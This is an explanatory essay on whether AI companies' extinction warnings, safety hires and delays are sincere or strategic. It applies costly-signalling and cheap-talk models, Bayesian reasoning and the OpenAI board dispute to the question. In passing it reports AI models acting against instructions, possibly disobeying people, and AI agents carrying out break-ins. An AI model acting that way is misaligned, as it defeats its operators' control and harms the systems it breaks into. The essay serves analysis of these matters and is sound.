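# Signalling Motives in AI Companies' Hiring and Public Messaging, and How to Tell Sincere Disagreement from Strategic Positioning

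## What is disputed about AI companies' statements and hires

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. They ask governments for regulation and hire philosophers, ethics advisers and safety researchers to work on the dangers. Some observers take the warnings and hires as expressions of belief, others as marketing or lobbying, and others as both. The dispute is about signals, which are acts or statements that observers use to infer something they cannot see directly, such as an intention.

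Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a tension in that the value of such a business depends on the continued spread of a technology that even its developers think could do worldwide harm. The offering still raised a record $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and eleven days after trading began the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down.

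Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that people might struggle to understand advanced systems or to intervene in time. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described recent break-ins by AI agents as early warning shots. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* collects these statements. Other leading figures reject the alarm. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips train and run many of the most powerful models, puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero, according to Hong's *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he names capture and centralised control of AI as the biggest danger.

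### The audiences

A chief executive's essay reaches customers, investors, possible recruits, regulators and the public on the same day, and the company may want something different from each of them.

A company's warning about its AI can help sales, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this point by joking that a system able to wipe out civilisation can presumably handle work emails. A warning can also hurt sales, because a bank or a hospital may not want a supplier that says its own models sometimes act against instructions.

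Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that any company selling shares on Wall Street must disclose potential risks to investors, though the company still chooses the tone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts Anthropic's risk factors among the most extreme in the history of such filings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document and concluded that the company was playing down the danger and trying to sound as normal as it could. The two judgements are compatible, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies going public, while Mowshowitz seems to compare the filing with what Anthropic tells everyone else.

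Recruits may be attracted by a company's mission. In their letter in the prospectus, Anthropic's founders call it "a deeply values-driven organization", and the company lists the loss of key staff among its risks. Researchers who worry about AI may be unwilling to work for an employer that dismisses their concerns, so a public warning can also help a company recruit them, as can hiring a respected safety researcher.

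Regulators and legislators can give a company rules it finds acceptable, or rules that burden others more. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei backed three bills on 30 November 2026 to tighten export restrictions on technology such as Nvidia's chips, and that OpenAI also supports them. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, Huang makes the opposite request to the same legislators, objecting to bans on selling American technology in China and saying that existing law is enough to govern AI.

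Companies mostly want the public's trust. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei agrees that the public takes a negative view of AI, but he blames a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, and denies that executives' warnings are the main cause. He also says that some people urged Anthropic to run a glossy, positive campaign, an idea he rejects. So at least some advisers thought the warnings were bad publicity.

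Each common suspicion about the warnings assumes that they are aimed at one of these audiences. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three suspicions and argues that all three are false. The first is that companies talk about danger to make the product look strong to customers and investors. The second is that they want to distract the public from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The companies' argument would be that only a few large firms can be trusted with a dangerous product, so the government should keep everyone else out. Huang has added a fourth suspicion, that the companies are asking for relief from the liability laws that already bind them. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government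 should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would face the first and third accusations. The suspicions do not fit together especially well, because a company that frightens legislators into action may also frighten its customers.

### Sincere and strategic statements

A warning can be both honest and self-serving, though much of the argument assumes it must be one or the other. A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is true or benefits the speaker's company. A statement is strategic if the speaker makes it for its effect on an audience, whether or not they believe it. There are four cases, because a speaker may or may not believe a statement, and it may or may not benefit their company. In the invented examples below, a statement benefits the company if it brings in money, staff or influence.

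| | The speaker would say it even if it did not pay | The speaker says it only because it pays |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes it** | A chief executive thinks that her next model could help someone make a pathogen. She says so in public, although her sales team expects to lose a large contract over it. | A policy director has thought for three years that untested models are dangerous, and has kept quiet. He speaks up in the month when a licensing bill would burden a smaller rival. |
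| **The speaker does not believe it** | A laboratory head finds talk of extinction silly. He signs a joint warning because his old friends have signed it and refusing would be awkward. The company gains nothing. | A founder considers his chatbot harmless. He tells investors that it may be too powerful to release, because that makes it sound valuable. |

The usual argument leaves out cases like the policy director's. His warning is both sincere and strategic, so a critic who exposes his timing has not shown that he lied. The chief executive in the upper left cell, who warns about pathogens, presumably wants her listeners to do something, so her statement is also strategic in the broad sense. She differs from the director because her company's gain does not drive what she says.

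Speakers will often be both sincere and strategic. Someone might issue a warning whether or not it was profitable, and still let the communications department choose the date, the newspaper and the wording.

A warning can also benefit a company without being made for that reason. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone within the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. Serazio answers that a warning can be both sincere and marketing, and that such warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". That qualification limits his claim to the warnings' effect in the market and leaves open which cell any speaker belongs in, because the columns depend on what the speaker would have said with nothing to gain. Outsiders get some evidence of that only when a statement harms the speaker's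 interests, so the dispute relies heavily on costly signals, meaning those that burden an insincere sender more than a sincere one.

### Truth, belief and timing

Any warning raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, and why the speaker is making it now. Arguments about control and experiments on models can help show whether the warning is true. The speaker's earlier or private statements can help show whether they believe it, and the dates of elections, bills and share sales can help explain the timing.

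Timing alone reveals little about motive, as Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 shows. The essay announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks, and set out the safety laws he wanted. A cynic could cite the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares that day, but nobody can say how much of it the essay caused, because the shares had slid the week before and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. The political timing is just as ambiguous. Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made AI legislation more likely, and Congress was negotiating a defence bill to which the export rules might be attached. Both a company seeking favourable rules and a frightened person who wanted Congress to act would have reason to choose that week.

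The dispute between Coxon and Huang mixed up the three questions. Coxon had made a claim about belief. Huang replied that the predictions have no grounding in science, which is a claim about truth. He then drew a conclusion about motive, saying that the warnings made "no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he did not know what the motives were. Even if the predictions are as baseless as Huang thinks, the people making them may be sincerely mistaken.

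Many people make the inference in the other direction, from a bad motive to a false claim. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. C. S. Lewis called a common form of it Bulverism, after Ezekiel Bulver, a boy he imagined in an essay of the 1940s. Bulver hears his father make a correct point about the sides of a triangle, and hears his mother reply that he says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he need never refute an opponent, and can just assume that the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected that one has to show that a claim is false before explaining why anybody holds it.

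Both sides of the AI debate have a great deal of money at stake. Amodei runs a company that may profit from a reputation for building powerful systems under careful control. Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion when Huang dismissed the danger, and a slowdown could reduce demand for its chips. LeCun, who is also unworried, runs an AI company that Alexander puts at $3 billion. A financial motive is not enough to refute a claim, because it would then refute both the statement that AI might end the world by 2030 and the statement that it certainly will not, and one of those has to be true.

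Motive matters when a speaker asks to be taken at their word. Listeners can examine the reasons for an argument without caring who is speaking. Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, and anyone can assess that reasoning. But they also write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Readers who cannot inspect the company's plans have only Altman and Brockman's word for the size of that cost, and have to ask whether the two would have written the same sentence if the cost had been trivial.

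A motive to speak makes a company's statement less informative, but it does not make the statement false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a one in five chance that a laboratory's unreleased model is dangerous, and the laboratory then announces that it is. If she is sure the laboratory would have said so whether or not the model was dangerous, her estimate should stay at one in five. A critic who grows more confident that there is no danger because the warning is self-interested is mistaken, as is an admirer who takes the warning as proof.

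Outside inspection reduces the need to trust a company. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers still rely on Anthropic for the data, but no longer rely on it alone for the conclusion. Huang's assurances deserve outside inspection too. When CBS News asked him why Americans should trust him, given Nvidia's incentives, he answered that his company's success depends on the safe deployment of AI, which may well be true but is something Amodei could also say of Anthropic.

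### What it means for a company to intend something

The speakers discussed so far have been individuals. A company has no single mind that believes or wants things, though both critics and defenders tend to talk about what "Anthropic believes" or "OpenAI wants".

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shows how many parties can influence the company's decisions. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Employees vote on a few limited questions. Mowshowitz reads this to mean that the founders will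 largely run the company and that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

People within AI companies also disagree with each other. *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, a Tom's Hardware summary of an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources, describes multiple employees of frontier AI companies who fear that their executives will put profit before safety. If an employee publishes a warning and a vice-president signs a contract that ignores it, it is not obvious which act expressed the company's view.

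A workable definition of a company's intention is what its decision-makers, meaning the people who can settle the matter whatever their titles, would do when its aims conflict. Their choices reveal little when the aims agree. An executive who cares about safety and one who cares only about sales will both fund research that makes a model safer and more pleasant to use. They will choose differently when safety means a late release or a lost customer. Anthropic expects such conflicts. Mills reports that the company concedes in its prospectus that its success depends on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than the safety measures meant to go with them.

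Both companies have made promises of this kind. Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control. These promises describe what the decision-makers would do if their aims conflicted. They are easy to make because the conflict lies in the future, and the people who made them will be among those who judge whether it has come.

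Under this definition, a hire may also be better evidence of the intentions of the person who made it than of the company's. Alexander retells a case from *The New Yorker* in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, brought in Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley presented executives with ways to avert an arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory, and Alexander cites it to defend Amodei's sincerity. If it is accurate, an outsider who took the appointment as evidence of OpenAI's intentions would have learned what Amodei wanted, but very little about what the company would do when his colleagues wanted something else.

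## When a statement or a hire reveals an intention

Hedley's appointment may have revealed little about OpenAI's plans, because a company with quite different plans might have appointed him too. A statement or hire is evidence of an intention only to the extent that someone without the intention would have been less likely to make it. They may be put off by what they would have to give up.

### Spence's model of costly signals

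The standard model of signalling comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, an employer cannot see which applicants will be productive but can see who has a degree. Spence assumed that studying takes less effort for productive people and, for simplicity, that it does not make anyone more productive. A degree can still sort the applicants if the extra pay it brings makes studying worthwhile for productive people but not for the others.

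AI companies can take the place of the applicants. Suppose some companies are committed to safety, meaning that their decision-makers would accept a late release or a lost customer to avoid serious harm, and others are not. Customers, recruits and regulators cannot tell which companies are committed, but they would treat a committed company better, and in this invented example that treatment is worth $2 billion. A company can try to show commitment by holding a finished model back for six months of outside testing. Both kinds of company lose the same sales by waiting. But the committed company wanted most of the testing anyway and cares about the accidents it may prevent, so its net cost is $1 billion. The uncommitted company gets nothing it values from the tests, so its cost is $3 billion.

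The committed company pays $1 billion to gain $2 billion, so it waits. The uncommitted company would pay $3 billion for the same $2 billion, so it releases its model at once. The audience can then tell them apart by looking at who waited. Economists call this outcome a separating equilibrium, and it requires that

cost to the committed company < benefit of being believed < cost to the uncommitted company.

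An action signals a company's commitment when it is harder for an uncommitted company to take than for a committed one. A $1 billion gift to a university may look generous, but if it costs an uncommitted rival no more and earns it the same credit, the rival can make it too.

Now suppose that consultants start selling a quick safety review, which costs a committed company $0.2 billion and an uncommitted one $0.5 billion. Both kinds buy it. Since every company has a review, the audience returns to its earlier belief, say that 40% of companies are committed. If it grants favours in proportion to that belief, a review is now worth 40% of $2 billion, or $0.8 billion, which is still more than either kind pays. Neither can safely drop the review, because the audience would assume that a company without one was uncommitted. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which both kinds keep paying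 for the same signal and the audience learns nothing from it.

There are also cases in between. If waiting still costs a committed company $1 billion and an uncommitted one $3 billion, but the benefit of being believed grows to $4 billion, some uncommitted companies will wait too, and the audience will trust waiting less. The imitation stops spreading when the audience thinks a company that waits is 75% likely to be committed, because 75% of $4 billion is the $3 billion that waiting costs an uncommitted company. With 40% of companies committed, this happens when two in nine of the uncommitted ones imitate. Waiting is still informative, but less than before. The AI business has become far more valuable in a few years, so a gesture that once distinguished a careful company may no longer do so.

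### What cheap talk can convey

A speech about safety is about equally easy for anyone to give. If it also commits nobody to anything and can't be checked at the time, it is cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still convey information, but conveys less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

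In the best-known version of their model, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the listener has to act on it. In our case, the number is how dangerous a company's model is, and the action is how strict a regulator makes the rules. The regulator wants strictness to match the danger, while the company wants it higher by some amount *b*, perhaps because strict rules burden its rivals more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

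If *b* is 0, the company can report the number and the regulator can believe it. If *b* is 0.1, the regulator can't trust an exact report. A company whose model rates 0.5 would report 0.6, the regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would add a bit more. The company can credibly send only a vague message, "low" or "high", with the line between them at 0.3. A regulator who hears "low" sets the rules at 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" sets them at 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. Any company below the line wants rules closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does better with "low", and the regulator can believe the message.

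The speaker can credibly send at most *N* distinct messages, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. *N* is seven when *b* = 0.01 and two when *b* = 0.1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, *N* is one and the listener learns nothing.

On this model, a listener who thinks Amodei gains from alarm can learn little from the precise figures in his risk estimate, except perhaps that he is more worried than not. A listener who thinks Huang gains from calm should treat his estimate of zero the same way. The model assumes the speaker is perfectly comfortable lying. An honest speaker could convey more, but only to people who already knew she was honest.

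Companies usually speak to several audiences at once, which can make their statements more or less informative. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons modelled the case of two audiences in 1989. To illustrate with invented numbers, a company with a dangerous model gains 3 if legislators believe the model is dangerous, because industry-wide rules would let it slow down without falling behind competitors. A company with a harmless model gains only 1 from the same belief. Either company loses 2 if customers believe its model is dangerous. In private, both companies would tell legislators that their model is dangerous and customers that it is harmless, so neither audience would learn anything. A public warning would leave the company with the dangerous model 1 ahead and the other company 1 behind, so only the company with the dangerous model would issue one.

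The prospect of losing customers deters a company with a harmless model from issuing the warning. If the warning drove away fewer customers, so that the loss was 0.5 instead of 2, that company would warn too, and legislators would learn nothing from the warning. How much the public can learn from a company's warning therefore depends partly on how its customers react.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists used Spence's idea to explain how a government can convince a rival that it is not bluffing. In 1997, James Fearon distinguished two methods. A government can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these methods differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two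 differences gives four mechanisms, two of which Fearon had left out. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The examples below adapt theirs to a single company.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether the cost depends on later conduct | Example |
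|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A company promises in public to test every model before release, and will lose officials' trust if it skips a test. |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start | No | A company builds a testing facility that it cannot resell or use for its products. |
| **Instalment costs** | Later | No | A company commits itself to years of outside checks on how it uses its chips. |
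| **Reducible costs** | At the start | Yes: the sender recovers the money if it follows through | A company spends heavily on making its models easier to interpret, and earns the money back only if it goes on to build products around that. |

Real signals usually combine these. The testing facility needs staff every year, so the company pays instalments on top of the sunk cost. If the company has boasted about the facility, that also ties its hands a little.

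Reducible costs are the least intuitive. Quek compares them to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. Packing takes effort, but someone who means the threat would have to pack anyway, so only a bluffer wastes that effort.

A sender can stop incurring instalment costs, unlike sunk costs. Quek points out that a promise of future instalments may need support from tied hands, meaning a penalty for breaking the promise. A company delaying a release has this problem because it can end the delay at any time.

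A tied-hands commitment binds a company only while breaking it would do the company more harm than good. Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New Yorker* that Altman "sets up structures that, on paper, constrain him in the future" and gets rid of them when the time comes, according to Tech Newsday's *New report challenges Sam Altman’s technical credibility*. This is one person's interpretation of a pattern, and OpenAI's pause of September 2026 counts against it, though the evidence for what the company gave up is Altman and Brockman's word.

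The size of the later temptation matters even if everyone is sincere at the start. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that an aggressive government could feign restraint for years and stop once it had the technology, because the prize would exceed any penalty set in advance. Another is what they call a type shift, in which a government that meant its promise changes its mind, or is replaced by people with other aims. Both worries also apply to a company that expects to build such systems. A promise by its present leaders may be good evidence of what they intend but poor evidence of how the company will act in 2030.

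Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country threatening war over territory. Each participant learned that the country's signal carried one of the four costs, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs made it more believable even at 2. The experiment shows what persuades people, which may differ from what ought to persuade them. In Quek's earlier game, players with strong resolve did sink costs more often, but seeing this did not make their opponents back down more often.

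### How easily a signal is faked

An outsider can also ask how easily someone could send a signal without having the quality it is supposed to indicate. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, calls this fakeability. For example, a Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which a slow gazelle cannot do convincingly. Poisonous frogs have bright skin, but harmless frogs can evolve it too. Rosenstock argues that cost can make up for fakeability, so the frogs' colouring would still work as a signal if it were costly enough for harmless frogs. On this view, cost and fakeability both describe what it would take, in money or anything else, for an insincere sender to produce the signal.

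Hiring a head of safety is weak evidence that a company intends to prioritize safety, because any company can announce such a hire. It is stronger evidence if the head of safety has blocked a profitable release and the model is still unreleased a year later. However, outsiders often see only the announcement, so a company that gives its head of safety real power may have trouble proving it.

Rosenstock argues that no method can detect intention itself. Two companies may publish the same ethical principles, one sincerely and the other to please customers and regulators. Even when the people who write such a document are sincere, it can badly mislead readers who take it as a forecast of the company's conduct, because the writers do not control the budget. A signal also becomes less informative once people reward it. If investors start to favour companies that employ a philosopher, companies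 with no interest in what philosophers think will hire them too.

Environmental claims offer some evidence that costly acts are better guides to a firm's intentions than cheap ones. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) measured the gap between 200 large European firms' environmental disclosure scores and their emissions performance. The gap was smaller at firms that used more renewable energy and at firms that invested more in environmental equipment. It was larger at members of the flagship stock indices, where investors watch disclosure scores closely. Outside validation of a firm's climate targets made no detectable difference. When the researchers switched to another agency's disclosure score, the effect of index membership disappeared but the effect of renewable energy remained.

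Part of that result is arithmetic, since buying renewable electricity usually lowers a firm's emissions figure. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because researchers can check what firms say against their emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how safely an AI company behaves.

Governments can avoid some of the difficulty by making the signal compulsory. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage gives the example of a government that requires companies to assess whether a language model could help someone make biological weapons, and to share information about how they tested it. If every company must run the test, outsiders learn nothing from whether a particular company ran it, but they can learn a good deal from the results.

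### Putting numbers on a signal

An observer can combine these considerations with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

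Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is committed to safety, which gives odds of 2/3. The company announces that it has hired a well-known safety researcher. The observer estimates that 80% of committed companies would do this and 60% of uncommitted ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.33, so her odds rise to about 0.89 and her probability to about 47%. If the company had also given the researcher a veto over releases, she would have estimated that 30% of committed companies would do both and 5% of uncommitted ones. That ratio is 6, which would raise her odds to 4 and her probability to 80%.

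| What the observer sees | Probability if committed | Probability if uncommitted | Likelihood ratio | Her probability, starting from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety hire | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| No safety hire | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A safety hire with a veto | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.80 |
| No safety hire with a veto | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

In the example, most committed companies do not grant a veto, but granting one is still strong evidence of commitment because hardly any uncommitted company would do so. A plain hire would raise her estimate of commitment by only 0.07, while the absence of one would lower it by 0.15, because most companies make such a hire. So even a critic who dismisses every safety hire as window dressing should think a little worse of a company that has made none.

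Nobody has counted how often uncommitted companies hire safety researchers, so any estimate relies on judgement. Writing the estimates down still helps, because it shows where two people disagree. An admirer and a cynic may agree that a committed company would hire a safety researcher but give very different estimates of how many uncommitted companies would.

Observers can go wrong by multiplying likelihood ratios for pieces of evidence that are not independent. In the example, multiplying the 1.33 for the hire by the 6 for the hire with a veto would count the hire twice. Dependence is harder to spot when two pieces of evidence share a cause. Suppose the company is about to sell shares and plans a publicity campaign consisting of a safety hire and a speech about safety by the chief executive. The speech alone would also have a ratio of 1.33, and multiplying the two ratios would move the observer's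 estimate from 0.4 to 0.54. But if the campaign always includes both, then once she has seen the hire, she can expect the speech whether or not the company is committed. The speech's ratio is then 1, and her estimate should stay at 0.47.

The correct second factor is the probability of the speech given the hire and commitment, divided by its probability given the hire and no commitment. The error grows with repetition. Five announcements from the same campaign, each treated as fresh evidence with a ratio of 1.33, would raise her estimate to 0.74. Critics can make the same mistake by counting five newspaper stories as separate evidence when all five rest on one unhappy former employee.

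### The CSET report and the OpenAI board

*Decoding Intentions* is mostly about governments. One of its three case studies covers military AI, and another covers American efforts to promote democratic values in AI. The third compares OpenAI with Anthropic, and it became notorious because Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document on the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Toner and her co-authors judged that the card had not worked very well as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company put out a similarly capable product. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they took this as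 a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had apparently set off. They classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost, and attributed the delay to a desire to encourage responsible norms in the industry rather than a desire to win a larger share of the market later.

Altman objected to the paper in an email that *The New York Times* saw and Futurism quotes. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", and that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how outsiders can read the intentions of companies and states.

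Accounts differ on what Altman did next. Toner claims he lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). According to The Decoder's summary of a *New Yorker* article, an unnamed source said directors compared notes and found that Altman had misrepresented some of them as favouring her removal. Altman reportedly conceded he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and described the discussions as normal boardroom debate.

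Altman's objection to the paper is weak evidence of a hidden motive. A chief executive who wanted Toner off the board would have complained, but so would one who was only worried about an investigation. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had no wish to protect Altman, yet he testified in 2025 that he too had thought the paper a strange thing for a board member to publish and had at one point supported asking her to leave. Misquoting the other directors would be much stronger evidence, because an executive without a hidden motive has little reason to do it. But that allegation comes from Altman's opponents and an anonymous source.

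Toner's judgement is open to the same questions. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. That connection might have inclined her towards Anthropic. But praising a competitor was likely to cause her trouble at OpenAI, where she sat on the board, and someone who cared mainly about her own position would have left the comparison out.

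On 17 November 2023 Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley removed Altman. He returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. In early accounts, the paper played a large part in the crisis, but testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 suggested it was more a late episode in a longer quarrel. Sutskever said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, and he had compiled a 52-page document for the board on what he called a consistent pattern of lying. Toner described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, and said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, as the Daily Journal (2026) reported. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about the directors' accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony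 or said he was unaware of them, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

### Does the delay of Claude still count in Anthropic's favour?

Anthropic's own account is close to the CSET report's. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. The delay did happen, and Anthropic gave up the chance to be first with the kind of product that later made a competitor famous.

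The size of that sacrifice is easy to overstate in hindsight, because ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. A sacrifice shows what a company is willing to give up only if the company foresaw the loss. Outsiders do not know how much Anthropic's founders expected to lose in 2022, and it may have been little. A start-up barely a year old, with no consumer business, could also have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power or a model that still made embarrassing mistakes.

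If an observer thinks half of start-ups committed to safety would have waited, and a quarter of uncommitted ones, then seeing a start-up wait should raise her probability that it is committed from 0.4 to about 0.57. If she thinks 45% of uncommitted ones would have waited, the probability should rise only to about 0.43. The size of the change depends mainly on how common such delays were among laboratories with no special concern for safety.

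Few people knew of the delay at the time, which counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because a company trying to impress people generally makes sure they know what it has done. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional, and an act that nobody meant as a signal may be more trustworthy for that reason. That advantage disappears once the company starts telling the story itself, because it then stands to improve its reputation with the next delay.

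The further claim that Anthropic wanted to discourage a race is less convincing today. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) says that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. This is a judgement about effects, and a company can speed up a race it sincerely regrets. But Anthropic now tells investors that its success depends on having the best models, which is hard to reconcile with a settled policy of letting others go first.

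Patell and Guest's type shift is relevant here, but the founders who held Claude back still control most of the votes at Anthropic, so the people who made the decision haven't been replaced. Their circumstances have changed, though. In 2022 they gave up uncertain revenue from a product with no proven market, while today a long delay would drive away existing customers and upset public shareholders. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and that November it postponed a training run. Those decisions are better evidence than the 2022 one of what the company will do with its next model, because it had much more to lose when it made them.

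## Whether warnings of danger work as advertising

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave up sales but attracted much attention. If the attention was worth more than the lost sales, even a company with no interest in safety would have had reason to do the same. The columnist Parmy Olson suspected something like this at the time, and described fear as the ultimate sales pitch in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times.

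### How a warning could sell a product

According to the advertising hypothesis, warnings of danger bring an AI company more business than they drive away. The usual argument is that a product able to do great harm must be powerful, and customers and investors want powerful products. A company that admits to dangers also looks honest, so people trust its other claims.

Each step in the argument that warnings work as advertising needs its own evidence. A researcher could test whether warnings make a model seem more capable by describing the same model to two groups, warning only one of them, and asking both how capable it is. She would have to track purchases to learn whether seeming capable increases sales. A hospital manager, for example, may be impressed by a model and still not want it near patients. She could also check whether people who hear a company admit to a danger then believe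 its other claims more readily. Even if every step held, a warning might do the company more harm than good by frightening customers or provoking regulators. And if the warning did make money, the company might still have issued it for some other reason.

Whether a warning works as advertising depends largely on what it warns about. A warning that a model can break into computer networks describes a skill that security departments will pay for. Amodei's warning in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years is also close to a sales pitch. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who says AI companies promise investors that employers will replace workers with AI and give the AI companies half of the saved salaries. A warning that a model may disobey people works less well as advertising, because it describes a defect in the product.

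Warnings of human extinction are unusual because customers can't escape the risk by avoiding the product. A bank therefore has little commercial reason to hold such a warning against the company that issued it, though it has strong reason to worry about a model that might delete its records.

### From criti-hype to the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He mainly criticised academics, journalists and film-makers who believed technology companies' boasts and then objected to the powers the companies claimed to have. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI systems such as software that is supposed to read emotions, treats criti-hype as an obstacle to good rules. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated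 on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners shifted attention to harms that such software was already causing.

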